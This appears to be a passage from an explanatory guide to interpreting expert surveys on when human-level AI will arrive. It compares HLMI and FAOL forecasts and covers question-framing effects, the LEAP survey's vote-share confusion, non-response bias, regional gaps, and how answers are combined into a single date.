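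Another difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected such a disruption could consistently give earlier dates for HLMI than for FAOL, but they would have to be nearly certain of it to explain the whole gap. In 2023 the median chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the two milestones are the same and a disruption would rule both out, the 2% should equal 30% multiplied by the chance of no disruption, which makes that chance about 7%. The typical respondent would then have to see a 93% chance of a disruption by 2043. The calculation is rough because it compares the medians of two groups, but the result is so extreme that the assumption can explain only a small part of the gap.

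Finally, respondents may have been thinking about adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. One form of the final question asks how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen", which sounds like a change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their review for RAND, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents read it the same way, they expected employers to keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought competition would prevent such a long delay, because a firm that kept its human chief executive would lose to rivals that had automated theirs. Respondents may not have considered that argument, though.

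Surveyors could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time for a random part of the sample.

| Explanation | Change to the survey | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Task" suggests something small or purely mental | Tell the HLMI group that tasks include physical work and whole jobs | HLMI dates move later |
| Thinking about particular jobs pushes dates back | Drop the job questions before FAOL, or put them before HLMI | FAOL dates move earlier, or HLMI dates move later |
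| Respondents expect a disruption to science | Give both groups the condition | FAOL dates move much earlier |
| Respondents think about adoption | Ask for two dates, one for when machines could do every job and one for when employers will use them | The first date falls close to HLMI and the second close to FAOL |

The former employee also suggests asking some people both questions. That would show whether individuals see a difference, although people who read both definitions on one page may adjust their answers to look consistent.

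Some of the evidence may already exist in the 2022 questionnaire, which let respondents explain how they had interpreted the questions and which considerations had mattered. A systematic reading of those comments could show how many people had robots or adoption in mind. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", now reports the results of the long-delayed 2024 wave. The dates of 2047 and 2116 may therefore be outdated, though the puzzle they pose remains.

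Most people who quote the survey give only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to both questions into one forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. The argument is that readers will remember only one figure, so it should reflect all the answers. The published HLMI date already pools answers to two forms of the question that give very different results, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle would have to split that date too.

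The objection to 2073 is that it is the date of neither event if respondents understood the two questions differently. The former employee thinks the definition of HLMI is closer to what people usually mean by AGI. But if respondents had small tasks in mind, FAOL may be the better guide, because few people would call a machine AGI if it couldn't do an AI researcher's job. The former employee would treat 2116 as "maybe never". The fixed-years question covers at most 50 years, and in 2023 the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%. For most people who were asked that question, the year in which the chance reaches 50% therefore comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond any answer they gave.

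Anyone quoting the survey should give both dates and both definitions. "Machines that can do every task by 2047" accurately describes one forecast, but "AGI by 2047" leaves out that the survey's other definition gave a date 69 years later.

### Naming the year or naming the probability

Respondents' forecasts also depended on whether the question gave probabilities and asked for years (fixed probabilities) or gave years and asked for probabilities (fixed years). In 2023, the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2040 in the fixed-probabilities group and 2057 in the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' forecasts.

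The effect was large in the answers about retail salespeople. Adamczewski found that when asked for the probability that machines could fully do the job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. When asked for the year by which that probability would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents said 2043 or earlier. So about half of one random group, but about 85% of the other, gave answers implying at least an even chance by 2043.

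The effect is not limited to AI researchers. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, found it for most of the tasks and occupations in the 2016 survey, and in earlier tests of the questions on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. One reader of Grace's 2017 post suggested that people round the current year down, answering in 2017 as if it were 2010. But that would make the dates from both kinds of question seven years too late, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Someone who expects HLMI in 2050 and thinks it is 2010 would answer "40 years", and the surveyors would record 2057. If asked about 40 years ahead instead, the same person would think of 2050, and the surveyors would again record the answer against 2057.

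Two other explanations seem more likely, though both are conjectures. The first is that a question such as "how many years until a 50% chance?" assumes that the chance will reach 50% at some point. A sceptic has to reject that assumption to answer "never", but can simply write 0% when asked for the chance within a given number of years. The second is that people with no settled view base their answers on the numbers in the question. Someone who vaguely thinks HLMI is possible soon and probable eventually may spread the 10%, 50% and 90% over years that are easy to imagine, such as 5, 20 and 50. Given 10, 20 and 40 years, the same person may start with a small probability and work up. Surveyors could test the second explanation by asking one random group about periods of 5, 10 and 20 years and another about 20, 50 and 100. If it is right, the two groups will give different chances for 20 years.

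Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate dates, because HLMI hasn't arrived, and even its arrival would settle little. If it came in 2045, the group whose 50% year was 2040 would have been closer, but a forecast of an even chance by 2057 also allows for 2045. The surveys used both forms for dozens of narrower tasks, so a researcher could check which did better on the tasks machines have since mastered. But the form that works best for a task five years away may not work best for one decades away. So the published forecasts' equal weighting of the two forms isn't a finding that the right date lies midway between them.

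A reader can avoid the problem by comparing only answers to the same form of the same question. These are the median answers from 2016, published by Grace, and from 2023, published by Adamczewski.

| | HLMI, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2016 | FAOL, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 30% | 50% | 3% | 10% |

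Both milestones move to earlier dates in every row. The form of the question therefore can't account for the shift between the two surveys, although it makes a large difference within each one. Mixing forms can hide the shift, because a reader who compared the 40 years in the first row for 2016 with the even chance within 40 years in the last row for 2023 would conclude that nothing had changed.

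### A question that gives no date

Some questions about human-level AI don't ask for a date, although people often treat the answers as forecasts. In a survey included in a 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to reach AGI.

This is a judgment about one route to AGI, and it is compatible with almost any date. A researcher could see a 20% chance that scaling alone will reach AGI by 2045 and a 50% chance that some new method will. If the two are independent, the chance that neither works is 80% times 50%, or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of AGI by 2045. This researcher would be among the 76%, but would still put the year when AGI becomes 50% likely earlier than 2047, the year the conference authors gave for HLMI. Another might be in the minority who have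 confidence in scaling but think it will take until 2080.

The result has some bearing on timing because, other things being equal, someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea should expect it later than someone who thinks more computing power will be enough. It also matters for forecasts that extend current trends in computing power, since most of these respondents doubted that scale would be enough. But "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, so we can't tell from the survey how strong those doubts were.

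Asking again in 2030 whether scaling up "current approaches" will work would not reveal a trend, because the phrase would refer to different methods than it did in 2025. If researchers add an important ingredient in between and most of them then say that scaling will work, they may have believed all along that the 2025 methods needed that ingredient.

### When the report changes the question

A survey's summary may describe a question that nobody answered, so finding the question there isn't always enough. In its first survey, in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow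 one 28%.

The questionnaire asked respondents to predict a share of votes, not the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* quotes the question as "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate's chance of winning is 70% or 90%, and you can't tell which from the 55% alone.

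titotal, the pseudonymous blogger behind *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the report mixed up three questions. The main text described the chance that progress would be rapid, a footnote described the chance that panelists would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked what percentage of them would choose it. The three have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly.

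In an example adapted from titotal, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't, because people disagree about what they have seen. The expected share is 23% of 85 plus 77% of 20, or about 35%, so the expert should write 35. Reading that answer as a probability would overstate the expert's belief by 12 points.

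The error can be much larger when a reader infers an expert's belief from the published figure. An expert with the same view of the panel who wrote 23 would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance, since 5% of 85 plus 95% of 20 is about 23. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid would also write 23. The belief and the vote share would be the same number only for an expert who trusted the whole panel to agree on the right answer.

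Nobody knows how many panelists made calculations like these. The question came with three and a half pages of scenarios and no reminder at the end of what panelists were being asked. One respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading it. titotal thinks many others probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was. If so, the original description may have been right for some answers and wrong for the rest, and the published average would combine answers to two different questions.

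By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The figure didn't change, so a reader who sees "23%" in an article has to check whether it comes with the old description or the corrected one. One of the report's authors had also agreed to make clear that panelists were only choosing the best match among three scenarios, since they couldn't answer "none of these".

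The institute asked the question indirectly so that it could score its panelists' accuracy. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also told titotal that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but noted that only a handful of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that this was the one most readers would want to quote. The proposed fix was to ask panelists directly for the chance of each scenario, which would record what they believed, and then ask separately how the panel would vote, which the institute could score.

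## Check who was asked and who replied

Two surveys with identical wording can give different dates because different people answered. Pollsters choose whom to invite from a list called the sampling frame, and only some of those invited reply. Either step can bias the result, but the remedies differ. If the list has no roboticists on it, spending more money or sending more reminders won't get their answers. If roboticists are invited but don't reply, the pollster knows who they are and can write again or compare them with the people who replied. This second problem causes non-response bias when those who reply hold different views from those who don't.

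### Who counts as an AI researcher

Pollsters have used the phrase "AI researcher", or something close to it, for very different groups.

| Source | Who counted | How people got onto the list | Who was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 poll | Computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | Unknown | Anyone outside Britain and the United States |
| AGI conference polls, 2009–2012 | People interested in building human-level AI | Attending the meeting | Researchers with no interest in that goal |
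| Conference-author surveys, from 2016 | Authors at leading AI venues | Publishing there the year before | People who publish elsewhere or not at all |
| Interviews, 2025 | Staff of leading AI companies, academics and a few others | Relevant papers, workshops or personal contacts | Researchers who have never considered the subject |

Attendees of AGI meetings gave earlier dates for human-level AI than other groups did, so a trend line from their polls to the conference-author surveys partly reflects a change in who was surveyed.

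Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the 2023 survey of conference authors still left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish there may care more about present harms than distant ones, so their absence could affect the survey's answers about risk more than its predicted dates for human-level AI.

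The list of researchers has also changed, though the rule for compiling it has stayed almost the same. The list AI Impacts drew on in 2022 was more than five times as long as the 2016 one, so most of the people on it were new. Many of them presumably entered the field after its big successes of the 2010s, and people who join a field because it is succeeding may expect more success. If so, the average forecast could have moved earlier as the field grew, even if every researcher from 2016 still held the same view.

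In 2023 the team went from two venues to six and collected about 21,800 names. The effect of this change is easier to check because researchers from the original venues also answered. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were about three months apart, and their dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) were six years apart. For all but two of the individual tasks, the groups were less than a year apart. The added venues therefore explain almost none of the 13-year move to an earlier HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, and at most six years of the 48-year move for FAOL.

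### Researchers inside and outside the leading labs

Only 21% of respondents to the 2016 survey worked in industry, a category much wider than the few companies that build the most advanced systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to learn how staff at those companies differ from academics, and reported the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at what the interviewers called frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and four had left one. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students, and the other five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

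The interviews were about AI systems that automate AI research. Most of the frontier staff saw a clear path to such systems through steady improvement of existing ones. Academics were more divided, and more of them expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the field, but added that people can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance either. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

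Participants explained the divide in several ways. All the frontier staff said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and one said leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former lab researcher thought people inside the labs had watched AI improve at close range and had seen earlier objections fail. Others said "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, and sceptics noted that companies with investors to please have reason to exaggerate. Lab staff may therefore be better informed, more credulous to begin with, or under pressure to sound confident, and the interviews can't separate these possibilities.

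These interviews also can't show how large the divide is. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. Most of the others had published or presented work on related subjects, so the academics in the sample had probably thought more about automated research than academics in general, and the real divide could be wider. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, used the transcripts to sort participants into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". With seven frontier staff and nine academics, reclassifying one person would noticeably change the results. Field and colleagues didn't ask for a 50% year, so nobody can use the interviews to adjust a survey date.

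### Response rates

| Conference-author survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% |

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which is outside the series, fits the same pattern, with 524 replies from 2,652 people, or 19.8%.

Whether the response rate fell between 2022 and 2023 depends on what counts as a reply. In 2022, 73% of those who answered finished the questionnaire, compared with 95% in 2023. If only finished questionnaires count, the rate rose from 12.5% to 14.4%. The 15.0% rate for 2023 also leaves out 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed. Including them would lower it to 13.8%.

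The response rate may have dropped much further since. AI Impacts wrote to tens of thousands of people for the 2024 wave, and the title of its published results mentions 1,580 researchers. If 1,580 people replied, and "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the rate was below 8%.

These rates are ordinary for surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% was typical when more than 20,000 people were invited. The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. A survey with an ordinary response rate can still produce a badly biased result, and comparing its rate with those of other surveys can't show whether this one did.

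### How far off could the median be?

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 researchers for the year by which they think human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the 150 (15%) who reply give a median of 2047. The 850 who didn't reply are more than half of the group, so their answers could put the median for all 1,000 almost anywhere, whatever the 150 said. If all 850 would have said 2030, the overall median would be 2030, and if they all would have said "never", it would be "never".

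The replies limit where the true median can lie only when more than half of those invited respond. If 600 people reply and 400 don't, the two extreme cases are that the missing answers are all very early or all very late. The true median would then lie between the 100th and the 500th of the 600 replies in order of date. That is a wide range, but the pollster could at least state it.

The 85% who didn't reply are very unlikely to share one extreme view, so the next table assumes a milder difference. It gives invented shares of researchers whose 50% year is no later than each date, if those who didn't reply were ten percentage points less likely or more likely than those who did to name a year by then.

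| | The 150 who replied | Silent 850, if later | Silent 850, if earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2040 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| By 2047 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| By 2060 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Median of that group | 2047 | 2060 | 2040 |
| True median of all 1,000 | | About 2058 | About 2041 |

A ten-point difference in opinion between researchers who replied and those who didn't therefore puts the true median 11 years later or 6 years earlier than the reported one. A small difference in reply rates is enough to produce that gap. In the "later" case, 415 of the 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI by 2047, and 75 of them (18%) replied. Of the 585 who expect it later, 75 (13%) replied. The first group was only about 1.4 times as likely to reply.

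A trend across surveys is more reliable than a single date as long as the bias in who replies stays the same. If researchers who expect human-level AI early were 1.4 times as likely as others to reply to each of two surveys, both medians would be too early by similar amounts, and the difference between them would be about right. But if this bias were present only in the second survey, the reported median would fall from 2058 to 2047 without anyone changing their mind. Public interest in AI rose sharply between the 2022 and 2023 waves, so this could have happened, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

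### What the checks found

Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias by collecting public information on random samples of 369 people who replied in 2023 and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

The shortage of senior respondents goes back to the first wave. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and 2,741 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,528 citations for non-respondents. The 2016 team called the differences small, but these two are too large to be due to chance. They fit Margaret Mitchell's guess that surveys like these attract "more junior people". Mitchell ignored the 2023 invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails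 from strangers asking her to do more work.

Missing senior researchers would bias the dates only if their forecasts differed from everyone else's, and neither the 2016 survey nor the 2023 one found that they did. But the 2023 comparison by citations covered only about 230 people, too few to rule out a difference of several years. Both tests also relied on the senior people who replied, and those who didn't may think differently.

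The 2023 invitation was vague, like the one in 2016, and gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts has published, opens by describing a study of progress in AI and doesn't mention dangers from AI on that page. The 2023 emails did name some of the team and their institutions and link to earlier surveys, so recipients could have learned more. In 2022 AI Impacts sent out versions with different logos and affiliations, some of which mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its concern about AI risk. Response rates didn't differ systematically, but other parts of the invitation varied too, and AI Impacts says it wasn't a careful experiment.

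Payment can help by bringing in people who don't care about the subject. In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a randomly chosen 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone, for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. The team doesn't report whether the two groups' answers differed. That comparison would be useful because the paid group includes people who would not have replied without the money, but with about 1,000 people invited in each group, it could detect only a large difference.

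### Did the unconcerned stay away?

Critics of the surveys have argued that researchers who don't worry about AI are less likely to answer a questionnaire from a group known for studying its dangers. If they are right, the widely quoted median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is too high. Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined the 2023 survey because of his opinions.

AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that people who disliked the questions should have quit on seeing them, and few did. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the extinction questions were the least worried people in the sample, the median would still be 5%.

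This calculation leaves out the 492 people who, like Dietterich, opened the survey and answered nothing. They were 15% of those who opened it. AI Impacts thinks they matter little, because they could see at most three pages of questions and only the third mentioned human extinction. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question on outcomes, 1,563 gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. In the worst case, if all 492 had stayed and answered 0%, those 1,563 would have been 49% of the total, and the median would have dropped just below 5%. Most of the 492 probably left for ordinary reasons such as lack of time, so the real effect must be smaller.

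AI Impacts also points to people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to have taken part out of concern. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. One table in the 2023 paper seems to contradict this, but it is probably wrong. It shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The same appendix gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group were above 10%.

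The evidence about respondents who had thought little about the subject makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the 5% figure. But uninterested people who reply may still think differently from uninterested people who don't. The demographic checks can't rule this out, because they compare non-respondents' jobs and citations but not their opinions. Of the 12 people who told AI Impacts why they had declined the 2024 survey, 2 said they feared consequences of such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

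In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If such people were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, which is close to the largest differences found between groups, the true share of researchers with that view would be 29%. If they were three times as likely, which seems implausible given how little the invitation revealed, the share would still be 17%.

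Only the opinions of people who didn't reply could settle whether non-response skewed a survey. Müller and Bostrom tried to collect some for their 2012–13 poll and got three answers. AI Impacts says non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to measure its effect. A cheaper test would be to compare people who replied to the first email with those who replied only after the fourth reminder. If the late repliers gave later dates or lower estimates of risk, people who never replied would probably differ even more in the same direction.

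### First degrees in Asia and North America

Where people took their first degree is one of the few known characteristics that affect both whether they reply to a survey and how they answer. In the 2016 survey, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than people with first degrees from North America. The forecast was 28 years away for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. After the 2016 team adjusted for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, North American graduates still gave waits almost three times as long as Asian graduates did.

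The size of the gap depended on the job. The 2016 forecasts below are the number of years from the survey until machines could fully take over each job.

| | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 169 |

The two groups almost agreed about truck drivers, which suggests that Asian graduates don't simply prefer small numbers. But only 97 people answered the question about every occupation, so each regional figure is based on a few dozen answers at most.

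The gap appeared again in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 figure of 44 years compares Asia with North America alone, and the 2023 figure of 11 years compares Asia with all other regions combined, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank.

No one has explained the gap, and the interviews by Field and colleagues make it more puzzling. Participants who knew Chinese research circles described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One professor from China said people there thought it was years away. Both findings can be true, because someone can expect machines to match people at every task within 30 years without expecting them to improve themselves explosively. The surveys also cover people who took a first degree in Asia, many of whom now work elsewhere.

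Because the regions differ so much, a change in their shares of the respondents moves the combined date even if nobody changes their mind. To see by how much, suppose that only Asian and North American graduates answer and that each group's forecast has the simplest shape, with the same chance of HLMI arriving every year. The Asian curve reaches 50% after 30 years and the North American one after 74, as in the 2016 survey. If a is the share of respondents from Asia, the combined forecast reaches 50% after t years, where

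a × 2^(−t/30) + (1 − a) × 2^(−t/74) = 0.5

The left-hand side is the average chance that HLMI still hasn't arrived after t years.

| Share of respondents with first degrees from Asia | Combined 50% year, in years from the survey |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 74 |
| 20% | 61 |
| 52% (as in 2016) | 45 |
| 60% (as in 2023) | 42 |
| 80% | 35 |
| 100% | 30 |

In 2016, 68 Asian and 64 North American graduates answered the HLMI question, so Asian graduates made up 52% of the two groups combined. In 2023 the numbers were 624 and 414, which raised the Asian share to 60%. That change alone would bring the combined date about three years closer. The calculation gives 45 years for 2016, which matches the published forecast, but partly by chance, because it leaves out Europe and the other regions.

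Asian graduates rose from 32% to 39% of respondents whose region the surveyors knew. The published HLMI forecast went from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023, and the changed mix could account for about three of those 21 years. Using the 11-year gap from 2023, it could account for less than one year (7% of 11 years).

Non-response made the dates in the 2023 survey slightly later, not earlier as critics suspect. Asian graduates gave earlier dates, but AI Impacts notes that they replied at only 84% of the overall rate. If they were 39% of respondents, they were about 46% of the people invited, and giving them that weight would move the date earlier by less than a year.

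The effect would be much larger if the mix of respondents changed more, for example if a survey added a large Chinese conference or stopped paying people in countries where payments are difficult to arrange. Pollsters can remove the effect by keeping each region's weight the same in every wave. They can do this only for characteristics they have recorded, and so far they have shown only region to matter much for the predicted dates.

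## Check how the answers became one figure

Two surveys can have different headline years even if they used the same questions and similar respondents, because there is more than one reasonable way to combine hundreds of answers into one date.

In the conference-author surveys, the surveyors fit a gamma distribution curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability. They then average everyone's curves, combining both forms of the question, and the headline figure is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

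Researchers also discard some answers before combining the rest. In 2023 Grace and colleagues dropped up to 1,356 of 17,793 answers about milestones, or 8%. Most of these were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time, but the chance that something has happened by 2050 can't be lower than the chance that it has happened by 2040.

Respondents never see the curves that the surveyors fit to their answers. The surveyors need a curve for each person to compare waves for the same calendar year, because the fixed-years question asks about dates a set number of years after the survey. The 2022 wave asked about HLMI by 2032, 2042 and 2062, and the 2023 wave asked about 2033, 2043 and 2063. The surveyors also need the curves to combine answers from people who named probabilities with answers from people who named years.

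### What the gamma curve assumes

In a gamma distribution, the probability density t years after the survey is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)

and the chance that the milestone has arrived within t years is the area under f from 0 to t. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total area equal 1.

For each person, the surveyors choose two numbers, k and θ. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the number of years to reach any given probability. The shape, k, determines how the chance of the milestone arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, changes over time. If k is 1, that chance stays the same. If k is above 1, it starts near zero and climbs, and if k is below 1, it is highest at the start and then falls.

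A curve with two adjustable numbers, k and θ, usually can't pass through three points, so the surveyors pick the values that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. Adamczewski found that the curve fit most people's answers acceptably but fit more than 15% of people very badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve reaches 99.98% by then, which turns one chance in ten of a longer wait into about one in 5,000. In the worst cases the curve matched two answers exactly and missed the 10% or the 90% answer.

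A gamma curve must also approach 100% eventually, so the method can't represent the view that human-level AI has a 30% chance of never arriving.

The curve also extends answers about nearer years to distant ones. Suppose someone in 2023 puts the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, the median answers that year. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 matches all three to within about half a percentage point. It reaches 50% in 2181 and 90% in 2389, although the person gave no estimate for any year after 2073. Someone who expected the chance to level off at 20% could have given the same three answers, but the chance they expected would never reach 50%.

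### Respondents who say "never"

In 2023, Grace and colleagues recorded answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100,000,000 years. In 2022, they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave. They report that the size of the 2023 figure made no difference. This is what one would expect, because a curve that takes a million years to rise is as flat over the next century as one that takes a hundred million.

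The substitution can still distort an individual's view. If someone sees a 10% chance within 50 years and thinks the chance will never reach 50%, the surveyors record both the 50% year and the 90% year as 100,000,000 years away. No curve can be at 50% and 90% in the same year, so the fitted curve is a compromise between the two.

Few people seem to have typed "never" in 2023. Among those who named years, the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, according to Adamczewski, which is what four "nevers" among the 875 people in this group would produce. In the 2012–13 poll, 28 of 170 people ticked "never" for the same probability, but that questionnaire had a box for it. The two polls asked different people about different milestones, so the box may not explain the whole difference. People who got the fixed-years question could express the same view by writing 0% for all three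 years, and any curve that rises late enough will fit those answers.

### Three invented respondents

Suppose Gita, Hugo and Inès each think that the chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, stays constant from year to year, so that k = 1 fits each of them exactly. The chance that it arrives within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the person's wait for a 50% chance. The table gives all the waits in years from the date of the survey.

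| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gita (short) | 2 | 15 | 50 |
| Hugo (middling) | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Inès (very long) | 46 | 300 | 997 |
| Median of the three waits | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Averaged curve | 5 | 38 | 521 |

The median wait for a 50% chance is Hugo's 30 years. After 30 years, Gita's curve is at 75%, Hugo's at 50% and Inès's at 7%, an average of 44%. Inès's curve is further below 50% than Gita's is above it, so the average takes another eight years to reach 50%. By then the three curves are at 83%, 58% and 8%.

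A long tail therefore pulls the averaged curve later, but there is a limit to how far one person can move its 50% year. If Inès had said 3,000 years instead of 300, the averaged curve would reach 50% after 43 years instead of 38. If she had said "never", it would take 43.5 years. The mean of the three waits has no such limit, and the 3,000-year answer would raise it from 115 years to 1,015. The median would stay at 30 years in both cases.

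The 90% year depends much more on Inès's answer. Gita and Hugo are almost certain after 200 years, so any later rise in the averaged curve has to come almost entirely from Inès's curve. If Inès's true answer was "never", the average should level off at 67% and never reach 90%.

Respondents who expect a short wait can also pull the average earlier. Among the 2023 respondents who named years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, which gives 2043, but their averaged curve reaches 50% in 17 years, which gives 2040.

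An average of probabilities also changes little with how sure a sceptic is. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, although the sceptic in the second pair thinks the event ten times less likely. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (multiplying them and taking the square root) gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But this method doesn't work when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

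### The 2024 reanalysis

In December 2024 AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, the source of the pooled date of 2073. Weinstein-Raun (2024), in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, announced it together with open code that lets anyone repeat the calculation. Adamczewski made three changes to the arithmetic:

- pooling the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), with equal weight for each
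- replacing the gamma curve with a flexible one that passes through all three of a person's answers
- using the median probability for each year, where the earlier analyses had used the mean.

| | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Reanalysis, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The reanalysis lists 2110 as the earlier method's 50% year for FAOL, although the published date is 2116, and it doesn't explain the difference.

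The pooled 50% year is 26 years later than the published HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the published FAOL date. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the difference. When Adamczewski tried the flexible curves separately, they barely changed the combined forecast, even though many of the individual gamma fits were poor. With HLMI and FAOL kept apart, the new method gave 50% years very similar to the published ones.

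Taking the median mattered much more for the 80% year. Pooling alone would have put it between 2110 and 2843, because the average of two curves always lies between them. In the reanalysis it is 2103, earlier than either. The median gives an earlier year because researchers are split over FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gives it a probability near zero and another a probability near 100%. The average of the two groups stays well below 80% until the sceptics' fitted curves rise, which may take centuries, but the median jumps as soon as the confident group makes up more than half.

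Neither is obviously the better summary. Adamczewski expressed "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same curve whether it is applied to the probabilities or the years. A policymaker who reads "80% by 2103" should know that the older method would have given a much later date from the same answers.

### Which figures can go side by side

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years people named, leaving out anyone who ticked "never". They did not fit curves to the answers.

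LEAP also reports medians of individual forecasts. Its methods paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), supports this choice with research in which a simple median did well across many settings. When the panel's organisers reweighted the experts' answers to match the list of people they had invited, their main conclusions did not change.

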